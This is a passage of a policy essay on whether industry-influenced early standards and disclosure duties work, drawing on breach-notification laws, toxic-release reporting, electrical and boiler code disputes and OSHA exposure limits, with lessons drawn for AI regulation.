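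One study found that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent; an earlier draft put the figure at 5.7 percent. The effect is modest, and its exact size is uncertain because many victims never complain. A notice might prompt some of them to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) extended the analysis to about twenty years of state laws and examined their provisions separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states. Basic notice laws reduced reports of identity theft by 3 to 5 percent. Laws that applied the duty to encrypted data reduced reports by about 10 percent, as did laws that required firms to notify a state regulator. But where states made firms disclose even breaches the firms judged low-risk,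 reports rose by about 5 percent.

The commenters who warned HHS about trivial notices may therefore have had a point. The result for encrypted data suggests that broad exemptions had a downside, but it is weaker evidence about the federal one, because so many states excused firms even when the thief had the key. More generally, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether breach disclosure laws work "far from settled".

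### Credit for good security since 2021

In January 2021 Congress amended the HITECH Act to further reward firms for good security. When HHS sets a fine, audits a firm or negotiates a settlement, it must now consider whether the firm has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include standards and guidelines that NIST develops under its founding statute, as well as other recognised cybersecurity programmes. The firm chooses which to follow. HHS may not increase a fine because a firm has no such practices.

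This standard is much looser than the encryption guidance because it describes how to manage security rather than what result to achieve. A firm that follows recognised practices may receive a lower fine, but it still has to notify patients when it loses unencrypted data. Congress thus kept the complete exemption from notification for encryption, which is easier to check.

In January 2025, HHS proposed requiring encryption of electronic health data, with limited exceptions. Under such a rule, hospitals would have to encrypt even if doing so didn't excuse them from sending notices, so the exemption would do little to encourage encryption. It would mainly spare firms from sending, and patients from receiving, notices about data that nobody could read.

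### Which of the four claims failed

Hospitals clearly wanted to avoid disclosure, since many of them encrypted their data to do so. But under the federal law, firms had little influence over the standard, which was not weak. NIST had written the publications behind it before the duty existed, for computer systems in general, and HHS had only 60 days to decide which methods to accept. Specialists also already knew how to test encryption, so HHS didn't have to base the standard on what hospitals were already doing. When commenters asked HHS to accept passwords, it could simply refuse because they didn't achieve the result the statute required.

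The claim that a weak standard will last is harder to judge, because the federal encryption standard was strong from the start. The closest thing to a weak standard was the harm threshold, which HHS tightened after a little over three years. HHS could do this by changing its own rule, without waiting for a private committee or Congress.

The state exemptions fit the original argument better. They also covered encryption, but many exempted "encrypted" data without setting a minimum strength or requiring that the key be safe. The federal exemption avoided this problem because Congress specified the result and HHS had a tested standard available. AI regulators mostly lack such a standard.

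## Toxic emissions: reporting that continued after standards arrived

Since 1987, US factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government has published the figures. In 1990 Congress ordered binding limits on air emissions of many of the same chemicals but kept the reporting duty. In the worked example, a firm that must keep reporting after a standard takes effect never wants the standard sooner, however weak it is. Industry therefore had little reason to ask for early limits on toxic emissions, though Congress still imposed them.

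### What factories report

In 1984 a gas used to make pesticides leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A month later Americans learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007). The Act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of chemical releases.

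A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. *TRI Reporting* (Conner, Timms and Forsythe, 2026), a guide for companies, gives the usual thresholds as 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way. For chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue, the threshold is 100 pounds or less. These thresholds depend on how much the plant handles, so a plant that releases very little may still have to report.

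The plant files a form for each chemical, stating how much it released into the air, water and land and how much it sent elsewhere for disposal. A 1990 law also requires it to state how much it recycled or treated. Reports are due by July 1 of the following year, and EPA publishes them online, where people can search by chemical, plant or zip code. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. They handled 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste and released about a tenth of that amount.

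The reporting law itself sets no limit on any of this.

### Limits with a legal minimum

Before 1990, EPA had wide discretion over hazardous air pollutants, and in two decades it issued standards for only seven. The old law required the agency to set limits that protected health with an ample margin of safety, which is hard to do for a carcinogen that may cause harm at any dose.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 took away much of this discretion. Congress wrote the first list of pollutants into the law itself (text on govinfo). The D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, counted 189 pollutants subject to regulation. EPA must set limits for each type of plant that emits them in large amounts, based on the best pollution control that plants can achieve.

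The Act also sets a minimum strictness for these limits, often called the floor. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. Suppose the 12 cleanest of 100 paint factories emit an average of 10 units of solvent for each tonne of paint, while the rest average 50. EPA may not set a limit above 10, even if the industry shows that 20 would be far cheaper. The D.C. Circuit (2008) noted that EPA may consider cost only when deciding whether to go beyond the floor.

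The floor is based on existing practice, as an early AI standard probably would be. But it is set by the cleanest eighth of an industry and every other plant must match it, so the other plants cannot get a weak limit by outnumbering the cleanest. This works only if the industry has some clean plants. If all 100 factories emitted about 50 units, the floor would be about 50 too.

Congress dealt with this by requiring EPA to assess the remaining risk eight years after setting a limit, and to tighten the limit if that risk is too high. EPA must also check every eight years whether pollution control has improved. Incorporating a standard by reference does not guarantee either check.

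Firms and regulators could still argue over how to calculate the floor. For plants that burn hazardous waste, EPA identified the technology used by the median plant among the best 12 percent it had data on, according to a later opinion on FindLaw, a legal database. It then based the limit on the worst-performing plant with that technology. If paint factories with the same equipment emitted anywhere from 8 to 30 units, this method would set the limit at 30 instead of 10. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 2001 the court rejected the method.

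Such disputes take years. In 2018, 28 years after Congress had ordered limits, the D.C. Circuit was still reviewing those for brick and clay plants. It rejected the industry's challenge, accepted part of the environmental groups' challenge and sent the rule back to EPA. The minimum made weak limits hard to defend in court but did not produce strong ones quickly. Meanwhile, the plants still had to report their emissions, so the public kept getting that information during the delay.

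### What publicity cost firms

The argument about weak, early standards holds only if disclosure costs firms enough to matter. Economists could use the inventory to test this because EPA published a large amount of new information about many companies at once.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the data that EPA released in June 1989. He measured each firm's abnormal return, which is the difference between its actual stock return and the return expected given the rest of the market. By this measure, shareholders lost an average of $4.1 million per reporting firm on the day of the release. Newspapers were more likely to write about firms that reported more pollution.

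Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that firms whose share prices fell most on the day their figures became public later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry. This is consistent with pressure from investors, but the worst-hit firms may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to remove.

Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation or lawsuits rather than to public disapproval. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, reviewed several studies of other bad environmental news, such as spills and prosecutions. In those studies, share prices fell by no more than the expected fines and cleanup costs, with no extra loss from a damaged reputation. If the same was true of the inventory, publicity hurt firms mainly by making regulation or lawsuits more likely. A disclosure duty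 for AI developers would then cost them little if investors expected neither. Cohen also reported a simpler form of pressure. Many corporate environmental managers told him they watched their competitors' figures closely to see how their own company ranked.

Drinking water offers better evidence on conduct, where binding limits already existed when disclosure began. In 1996 Congress required local water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on the contaminants in their water and any legal limits the suppliers had broken. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, while smaller ones could make it available less directly.

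In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) compared violations at 517 Massachusetts drinking water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Before suppliers had to mail reports to customers, a large supplier broke a rule about once every two years. The requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test nationally, using data on more than 46,000 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish reports with similar ones that did not, and compared how violations changed in each group. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Mailing the reports made little reliable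 difference beyond publishing them in a newspaper.

It is less clear why this happened. Most customers cannot change their water supplier, so lost sales are an unlikely reason. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure as the explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. But the national study found no difference by customers' income or politics, and concluded that learning and better procedures were perhaps the most likely explanation.

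These results support keeping disclosure after a standard takes effect, because the suppliers were already subject to the limits and broke them less often once they had to tell customers. They are weaker evidence about commercial firms, since about half the suppliers were publicly owned and most of the private ones were non-profit.

### Doubts about the figures and about disclosure in general

Some of the reported improvement may not reflect a real drop in pollution. The inventory requires no measurements beyond those that other laws already require. A plant without measurements can use a reasonable estimate, such as a published average for its type of equipment, so it could report lower emissions by changing how it estimates them. Cohen noted that a company could also move down the rankings by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier.

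Hamilton's result does not depend on accurate figures, since investors reacted to whatever firms reported. Inaccurate figures are a bigger problem for Konar and Cohen's result, because the firms that suffered most from their first reports also had the most reason to revise their estimates. In the water studies, suppliers might have changed when or where they took samples to avoid detecting violations. An earlier study found some suppliers doing this, but Baker and colleagues could not check for it nationally because the records were on paper.

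The national totals do not show whether disclosure reduced emissions. EPA reports that releases fell by 54 percent over 25 years while the economy grew by 75 percent, but the air limits took effect during the same period. According to Borst (2025), in *EPA*, releases then rose by about 10 percent between 2021 and 2023, although they remained 21 percent below their level a decade earlier. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, observed that the existing evidence consisted mainly of studies of share prices, which can show that investors noticed the figures but not that disclosure caused the fall in emissions.

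A standard can make the reports more accurate. If an air rule requires a plant to test its smokestacks, the plant must use the results in its inventory report instead of a rougher estimate. If reporting had ended when the rule took effect, it would have ended just as the reports became more reliable.

Other critics, such as the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because it depends on too many people doing difficult things well. Lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must present it clearly, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and change a decision because of it. Most people lack the time or desire to do this, and each new disclosure competes with the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep adding disclosure duties because they look helpful and cost the government little.

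Their argument fits loan documents and medical consent forms better than it fits the inventory, which has many expert users. GAO found that nearly every EPA programme used the data, as did states planning for emergencies. The Internal Revenue Service used it to find companies that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The journalists and investors Hamilton studied could also use the data without the average resident reading it. The public may still react to some of the figures, since Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded.

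Part of the criticism does apply. Cohen noted that the inventory gave pounds of each chemical but not how dangerous it was, which could direct attention to the wrong plants. A small release of a potent carcinogen can matter more than a large release of a mild chemical. EPA later built a model that combines the reports with data on toxicity and population. *Poison in the Air* (Younes, Kofman and colleagues, 2021), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, used EPA's modelled data to map the neighbourhoods where residents breathe industrial carcinogens. More than thirty years after Congress ordered the limits, the reports were still helping to show where the limits had left people at risk.

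### Loosening the duty without a standard

Opponents of a disclosure duty can ask the government to loosen it without adopting a standard in its place. EPA loosened the reporting duty for toxic emissions in December 2006.

Since 1995, a plant that released or otherwise managed no more than 500 pounds of a chemical as waste in a year had been able to file a short form that named the chemical but gave no amounts. According to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, the 2006 rule raised the limit to 5,000 pounds of waste, of which the plant could release up to 2,000. It also allowed the short form for some persistent chemicals if the plant released none. BuildingGreen's *EPA Eases Requirements for Chemical Release Reporting* reports that EPA had considered collecting reports only every other year but decided against it.

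The short form resembles a safe harbour because a plant that keeps its waste low can avoid detailed reporting. In its *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006), EPA said it wanted to encourage recycling and treatment instead of releases. The new terms did favour plants that recycled. But a plant releasing 600 pounds, which once had a reason to cut to 500, could now release more than three times as much and still use the short form.

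GAO's account of the rulemaking shows pressure from the White House more clearly than lobbying by firms. The Office of Management and Budget had urged EPA for years to reduce the burden on industry, particularly small businesses. EPA's working group had rejected a higher threshold for ordinary chemicals because the public would lose information. In mid-2006 senior managers restored that option at the budget office's direction and rushed the rule through to meet a promised deadline. The agency's programme offices had no chance to review it. A large majority of public comments opposed the rule.

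EPA estimated that the change would affect less than 1 percent of the pounds reported nationally. GAO looked at individual places and found that more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports could disappear, and that over 3,500 plants would no longer have to give any figures. The expected saving was about $6 million a year, or roughly $270 for each lost report, and GAO thought even that estimate was too high. Any firm that pushed for the rule therefore probably cared more about keeping its figures out of public view than about saving money.

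Congress reversed the rule in a spending law in March 2009, and EPA restored the old thresholds that April. The looser duty had lasted a little over two years, less time than the harm threshold for health-data breaches. Attorneys general from 12 states and EPA's scientific advisers had objected to the rule. Existing users who would lose information may be a disclosure duty's best protection, and a new duty for AI developers would have few of them at first.

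### The inventory today

The duty to report is still growing. The Toxics Release Inventory covers 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026), up from 581 and 30 in GAO's 2007 report. In February 2026 EPA added PFHxS, another of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. The reporting threshold is 100 pounds and the first reports are due in July 2027, according to EPA's *Businesses Now Required to Track and Disclose Releases of PFHxS* (2026).

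Publication is less secure. EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools*, last updated on November 4, 2026, lists 2024 as the latest year in its main search tools and gives no date for the next update. TRI Explorer, one of the most used tools, was offline. The delay may be short, as most of the tools received their previous update in mid-November 2025. However, Mulkey (2026) reported in August, in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, that the agency's estimates of local cancer risk were missing this year. Communities had used them for decades to hold polluters to account. The government has also put a separate programme for reporting greenhouse gases on hold, and the Environmental Integrity Project had to obtain the 2024 figures through a freedom of information request (*EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*).

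The limits can be suspended too. In 2025 President Trump exempted a chemical plant in southeastern Texas from new air pollution rules. *Trump Waived Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant. It’s Spewing Carcinogens* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), describes new measurements by air monitoring experts, who found waves of cancer-causing emissions reaching a nearby neighbourhood. The inventory would show such a plant's releases only as yearly totals, which the company measures or estimates itself.

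## Steel conduit and the electrical code: how firms win votes in standards bodies

Firms could not vote on the minimum strictness of the toxic air limits, which Congress set by statute, but they do vote on private standards, on the committees that draft them and sometimes at meetings of the whole membership. In 1980, US steel companies won a vote that kept a competing product out of the national electrical code. The lawsuit that followed left an unusually detailed record of how they did it.

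### A private vote that governments turned into law

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, then had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials. Every three years it revises the National Electrical Code, which sets requirements for wiring in buildings. The code is not itself law, but the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that many state and local governments routinely adopted it with little or no change. Private laboratories normally refused to certify electrical products that did not meet the code, many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and many contractors would not use products outside it. A manufacturer therefore needed the association's approval even where no government had adopted the code.

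Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 nearly all of it was steel. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had developed a plastic version that bent easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But there were scientific grounds for concern that it might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

In September 1978, Carlon asked the association to approve plastic conduit. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (2d Cir. 1987), a panel of technical experts examines each proposal, and no single interest may hold more than a third of its seats. The panel rejected plastic conduit at first, then approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more evidence and demonstrated it in the field. The proposal went to the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where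 a simple majority of the members present could accept or reject it.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with others in the industry to bring as many voters as possible to that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend. Allied supplied 155 of them, including sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships and expenses, or roughly $435 a recruit. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

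The meeting sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted to send it back, the other members had favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164. Some of those 390 may also have had an interest in the outcome, since Carlon had sought support from plastics companies and a fire marshals' association, though it had not recruited new members. Carlon did not realise until mid-April that the meeting could return a proposal to the panel. By then it was too late to recruit voters, because new members had to wait 30 days before voting.

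Carlon appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel makers had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Carlon also requested an interim amendment, but this failed because the matter was not urgent enough. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel makers had delayed approval by three years for low buildings and six for taller ones.

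### What the courts decided

Carlon sued Allied under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe, but that it had still subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples.

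The trial judge overturned the verdict. In *Noerr*, a 1961 case about a railroad publicity campaign against the trucking industry, the Supreme Court had held that firms do not break antitrust law by asking the government for laws that hurt their competitors. The judge thought the same protection covered Allied because governments adopted the electrical code so readily that the association resembled a legislature.

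The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that no government had given the association official authority, and that many of the people who made its decisions had a financial interest in restricting competition. The Court accepted that influencing the association might be the most effective way to influence electrical law, but held that this did not excuse Allied's conduct, just as effectiveness would not excuse bribery. The Court distinguished persuading an independent body from casting the deciding votes, as Allied had arranged to do. Firms could still present evidence to a standards body or lobby legislatures directly.

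Brennan called the case "close to the line". Justice Byron White, dissenting, objected that people who help write safety codes would now face antitrust suits whenever their efforts reduced competition.

The ruling does little to protect the public from weak standards. Carlon could sue because it had lost sales. If the steel and plastic makers had instead agreed on a code allowing both to sell conduit that gave off toxic fumes, neither group would have lost profits, and the people living in the buildings would have had trouble turning a safety complaint into an antitrust case.

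### Influence without a vote

Firms can also influence how a standards body interprets a standard it has already written. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low, which could make the boiler explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's large customers with a device that included a time delay.

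A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the requirements, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. He treated it as unofficial, so he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee, and an ASME employee signed it without checking it.

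The reply condemned time delays, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. The reply's reasoning was faulty, because a device could make up for the delay by acting at a higher water level. ASME told Hydrolevel in 1972 that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers remained wary. An internal investigation then cleared every ASME official. The vice president's part in the letter became public only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

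The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though they had acted for their own benefit. It reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that a narrower rule would have encouraged ASME not to look for it. The Department of Justice had begun another antitrust case, *U.S. v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers Inc*, nine months before the reply went out, but the pending lawsuit was apparently not enough of a deterrent.

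Lawsuits matter here partly because the FTC never adopted the rules it proposed in 1978 to regulate standards bodies directly. In the conduit case, the Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* supported Carlon, but accepted that a firm could generally give a standards body accurate information about safety problems with a competitor's product.

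### What the rules of standards bodies prevent

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits US standards bodies whose procedures meet its minimum requirements, which are similar to the conditions in Circular A-119. Each body classifies committee members by the business interests of their employers or sponsors, usually as producers, users or "general interest" (ANSI, 2025). On a committee that writes safety standards, no group should have more than a third of the seats.

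This limit is flexible. ANSI describes it as the historical criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds the limit has to seek members from other groups, but it can keep working while it looks. ANSI requires a test of whether one interest dominated the process only if someone complains in writing.

How well the limit works also depends on the voting rule. ANSI gives the example of a committee that can adopt a standard if most members vote and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. Suppose a committee has 30 members, 10 of them producers, and everyone votes. The producers need 10 of the other 20 members to pass a weak standard, but only one to block a strong one, because 19 votes out of 30 is less than two-thirds. If that one member abstained instead, the standard would still fail, since 19 out of 29 also falls short.

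The one-third limit therefore protects better against a weak standard adopted early than against delay, so it helps less where a disclosure duty starts only once a standard exists.

The limit's effect also depends on how the groups are defined. "Users" can be companies that buy a product and want it to be cheap. ANSI suggests adding categories such as consumers, labour and the directly affected public "where appropriate", but does not require them. On an AI committee, developers and the businesses that build on their models could fill two-thirds of the seats without breaking the limit, although their interests would not always match.

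The limit would not have stopped the steel makers either. The expert panel had one, but the steel makers won at a larger meeting that had none. The limit also would not have helped in the boiler case, because the chairman never put the question to his subcommittee.

Public comment addresses a different risk, that a committee might adopt a standard before outsiders notice. Under ANSI's rules, a standards body must announce its proposals and invite comments. It must try to resolve each objection and explain its decision to the objector in writing. Committee members see any unresolved objections and may change their votes. But they may also reject any objection once they have considered it, and people without technical knowledge may struggle to write a persuasive one.

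An objector can then appeal, first to the standards body and later to ANSI. Standards bodies must hear appeals about procedure, including whether a technical issue received a fair hearing, but they need not reconsider whether the committee reached the right answer. Carlon lost its appeal on similar grounds, because the steel makers had followed the letter of the rules. ANSI's review board must reject a standard that is contrary to the public interest, which could include a dangerously weak one, but some accredited bodies can approve their own standards without its review.

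The antitrust rulings gave standards bodies a reason to take appeals seriously. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal*, a trade press report, describes a later dispute over the electrical code. Cote defended the fire association's procedures, arguing that its Standards Council needed full authority over appeals so that the association could police its process "as the antitrust laws require". Bravin, who brought the appeal, complained that the decision against him did not address what counted as consensus.

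ANSI also requires a standards body to revise or reaffirm each standard within five years, though ANSI can allow extensions up to ten years. If the body does neither, ANSI withdraws the standard. This resembles a sunset clause, but a committee can reaffirm an old text without changing its substance, and a law that has incorporated the old edition by reference stays in place after the standard is withdrawn.

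### Whether private standards are weaker

Fair procedures can still produce weak standards if the people at risk are not on the committee. The legal scholar Robert Hamilton raised this concern in a 1978 article on private standards in federal safety and health rules. The Second Circuit cited his warning that standards bodies may lack "sufficient participation by consumers, workers, and small business", and may neglect noneconomic interests when most participants represent economic ones. This evidence concerns who takes part and does not establish how strict the resulting standards are.

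*Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) examined strictness more directly. Cheit doubted that private standards always settle at the lowest common denominator, as many critics expected. The critics' concern was that private bodies depend on their members and might weaken a standard to keep firms from leaving, but Cheit noted that outsiders often enforce "voluntary" standards. Gas utilities generally would not install an appliance unless the industry's laboratories had certified it, and large retailers wrote private standards into their purchase orders. A manufacturer that walked out of the committee would still have had to meet the standard to sell its products.

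Cheit compared public and private standards for grain elevators, woodstoves, aviation fire safety and gas space heaters. According to the publisher's summary on IndiePubs, he found some of the private standards "surprisingly strict", but government was better placed to study accidents and pay for research. Four comparisons cannot show how often private standards are strict, but they are evidence against the view that private committees always favour weak ones.

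Private bodies can also write more standards than government agencies. Cheit noted that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen product safety standards since 1973, several of which courts struck down, while Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had more than 500 in force. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) defends private initiatives by their results, crediting them with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide. Outsiders can count dolphin deaths, so they can tell if a scheme is failing. For AI, disclosure reports may be the nearest equivalent to such a count.

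In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of firms in the United States and Europe to study who gets their way in international standards bodies. They found that influence depended less on a country's economic power than on whether its national standards organisations supplied information in time and presented a single position. European organisations did this better than the fragmented American system. Carlon had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 1980, when it learned how the vote worked too late to act. Büthe and Mattli's findings show which firms and countries succeed, but not whether the winners make standards less safe.

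### Blocking a rival or lowering the standard for everyone

In both court cases, firms that wanted to exclude a competitor argued for the stricter position. The steel makers wanted the code to keep out tubing that might give off toxic fumes, and McDonnell & Miller wanted no delay before the fuel stopped. This fits Salop and Scheffman's account of firms raising their rivals' costs better than the idea that firms always lobby for weak standards. The cases are strong evidence that firms can control what a standards body decides, but not that they use this control to lower safety for everyone.

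Court records probably exaggerate how often firms use standards to block rivals, compared with how often a whole industry obtains a lenient standard. An excluded rival knows it has lost sales and can sue for triple damages. When a standard is lenient, every firm in the industry benefits, so none has a reason to complain, and the people who bear the risk may never hear of the committee. Cheit's comparisons avoid this bias because he did not rely on lawsuits, and they give mixed results.

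A replacement clause could make rivals more likely to cooperate. Steel and plastic makers fought because approval for one meant lost sales for the other. If a weak AI standard ended reporting for all frontier developers, competing developers would all save money. Members who are not developers would then be the main obstacle to such a standard, so it matters who sits on bodies such as the European committee now writing AI standards. Some of the best-known disputes over whether industry loosened a limit for everyone concern workplace chemicals, where a higher limit could save money for every employer that used the substance.

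## Workplace exposure limits: industry standards adopted in 1971 and still in force

US employers must keep the air their workers breathe within legal limits for about 470 chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted most of these limits in 1971, its first year, from a list that a private association had published in 1968. According to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade news report, 95 percent of the limits had not changed since 1971. This case is a good test of whether early standards are weak and whether weak standards last, although it doesn't involve a replacement clause, because no disclosure duty ended when OSHA adopted the limits.

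### Two years to adopt existing standards

Before 1971, no federal rules covered hazards across general industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA. Section 6(a) of the act, whose text is in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, gave the agency two years to adopt existing national consensus standards and "established" federal standards, such as rules that already bound government contractors. OSHA had to adopt each standard unless it would not improve safety, and if two conflicted, it had to choose the one that protected workers better. It did not need to publish a proposal, invite comments or hold a hearing.

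OSHA's regulations, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope*, explain why Congress allowed this. It wanted standards "as rapidly as possible", and it expected them to be ones that industries already knew and that affected people had already had a chance to comment on. Congress assumed that these earlier procedures had served the purpose of a public rulemaking.

That assumption was doubtful for most of the chemical limits. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) traces about 400 of them to the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. Despite its name, this association of workplace health specialists was private, and it did not write consensus standards. Its limits qualified for adoption because the Labor Department had already imposed them on government contractors. Only about 25 limits came from consensus standards,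 issued by the body now called ANSI.

In August 1971 OSHA printed the limits in its own regulations, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a ruling by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals. Printing them had the same effect as incorporating them by reference, because the association could revise its list every year without changing the law.

The Senate committee behind the Act had written that early standards must be "constantly improved and replaced", but the Act set no deadline for reviewing them and no expiry date. OSHA could adopt a limit in 1971 without examining the evidence for it. To tighten or otherwise change that limit, the agency had to use section 6(b), which requires a published proposal, time for comments, a hearing if anyone asks for one, and substantial evidence for the new limit.

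### Company influence on the 1968 list

The best-known criticism of the association's limits is *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988). Castleman and Ziem read the association's 1986 documentation for nearly 600 substances. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 of these, and for 15 it was the only evidence. They sought the originals from the companies, the association and government files, but found far less than half. Some of the information had reached the committee only by telephone.

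They also found that employees of Dow and DuPont had led the drafting of limits for their own companies' products. But Dow's representative joined the committee in 1970 and DuPont's in 1972, so neither arrangement can explain the 1968 list. The 1986 documentation also includes many decisions made after that list. The evidence about the limits OSHA adopted comes from a few individual chemicals.

One was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. In the mid-1960s the committee proposed cutting the limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50, largely because a study had found effects in animals at 100 ppm. Its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, then met 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee postponed the change, so OSHA adopted 500 ppm in 1971. In 1974, after reports that workers had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. The industry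 met the new limit and soon resumed its growth.

The committee had raised the limit for arsenic fivefold in 1948, the year a study found strong evidence of cancer among exposed workers. It later defended the higher limit with a confidential report from a smelting company's medical director. OSHA adopted this limit too, then made it 50 times stricter in 1978. For asbestos, the association kept one limit from 1946 to 1970. Egilman and Reinert conclude in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that people knew the limit was inadequate when it was first proposed.

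Companies also tried to influence the list more generally. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 memo in which DuPont called sending data to the association "particularly important" where it thought a limit was too low, meaning too strict.

Firms may have wanted weak limits for reasons other than the expense of meeting strict ones. Hervey Elkins, a state health official who sat on the committee for many years, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above those they used in their own plants. A high official limit was still useful to them because regulators treated it as a reference point, and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit could argue that exposure below it was safe. The weak standard in the earlier worked example saved firms only the cost of reporting, but a weak standard that also helped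 them in court would be worth more to them.

Castleman and Ziem's paper drew several replies in the same journal. In one, Stokinger asked whether there was any alternative to the association's limits. Companies held most of the data on workers' exposure and health, and no law made them share it. In 1969 Stokinger had himself called the chemical industry's contribution of data "pathetic". The association maintained that company representatives did not officially vote. Castleman and Ziem thought this misleading, because those representatives were drafting the limits.

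For *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) collected 158 data sets on exposure and ill effects in people from studies that the association had cited in 1976. In most of the studies where exposure was at or below the limit, some people still suffered ill effects. The limits matched the exposures in the cited studies more closely than they matched the harm, which suggested that the committee had often chosen levels it thought industry could achieve. That would make the limits weak even if no company had lobbied for them. A commenter on the public health blog The Pump Handle (2007) similarly thought the problem was "likely deeper" than company participation, and added that the association had since changed its procedures.

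The association kept revising its list. According to RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, a campaign newsletter, it tightened 234 limits and added 168 while OSHA adopted 12 new ones.

### Benzene: from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in sixteen years

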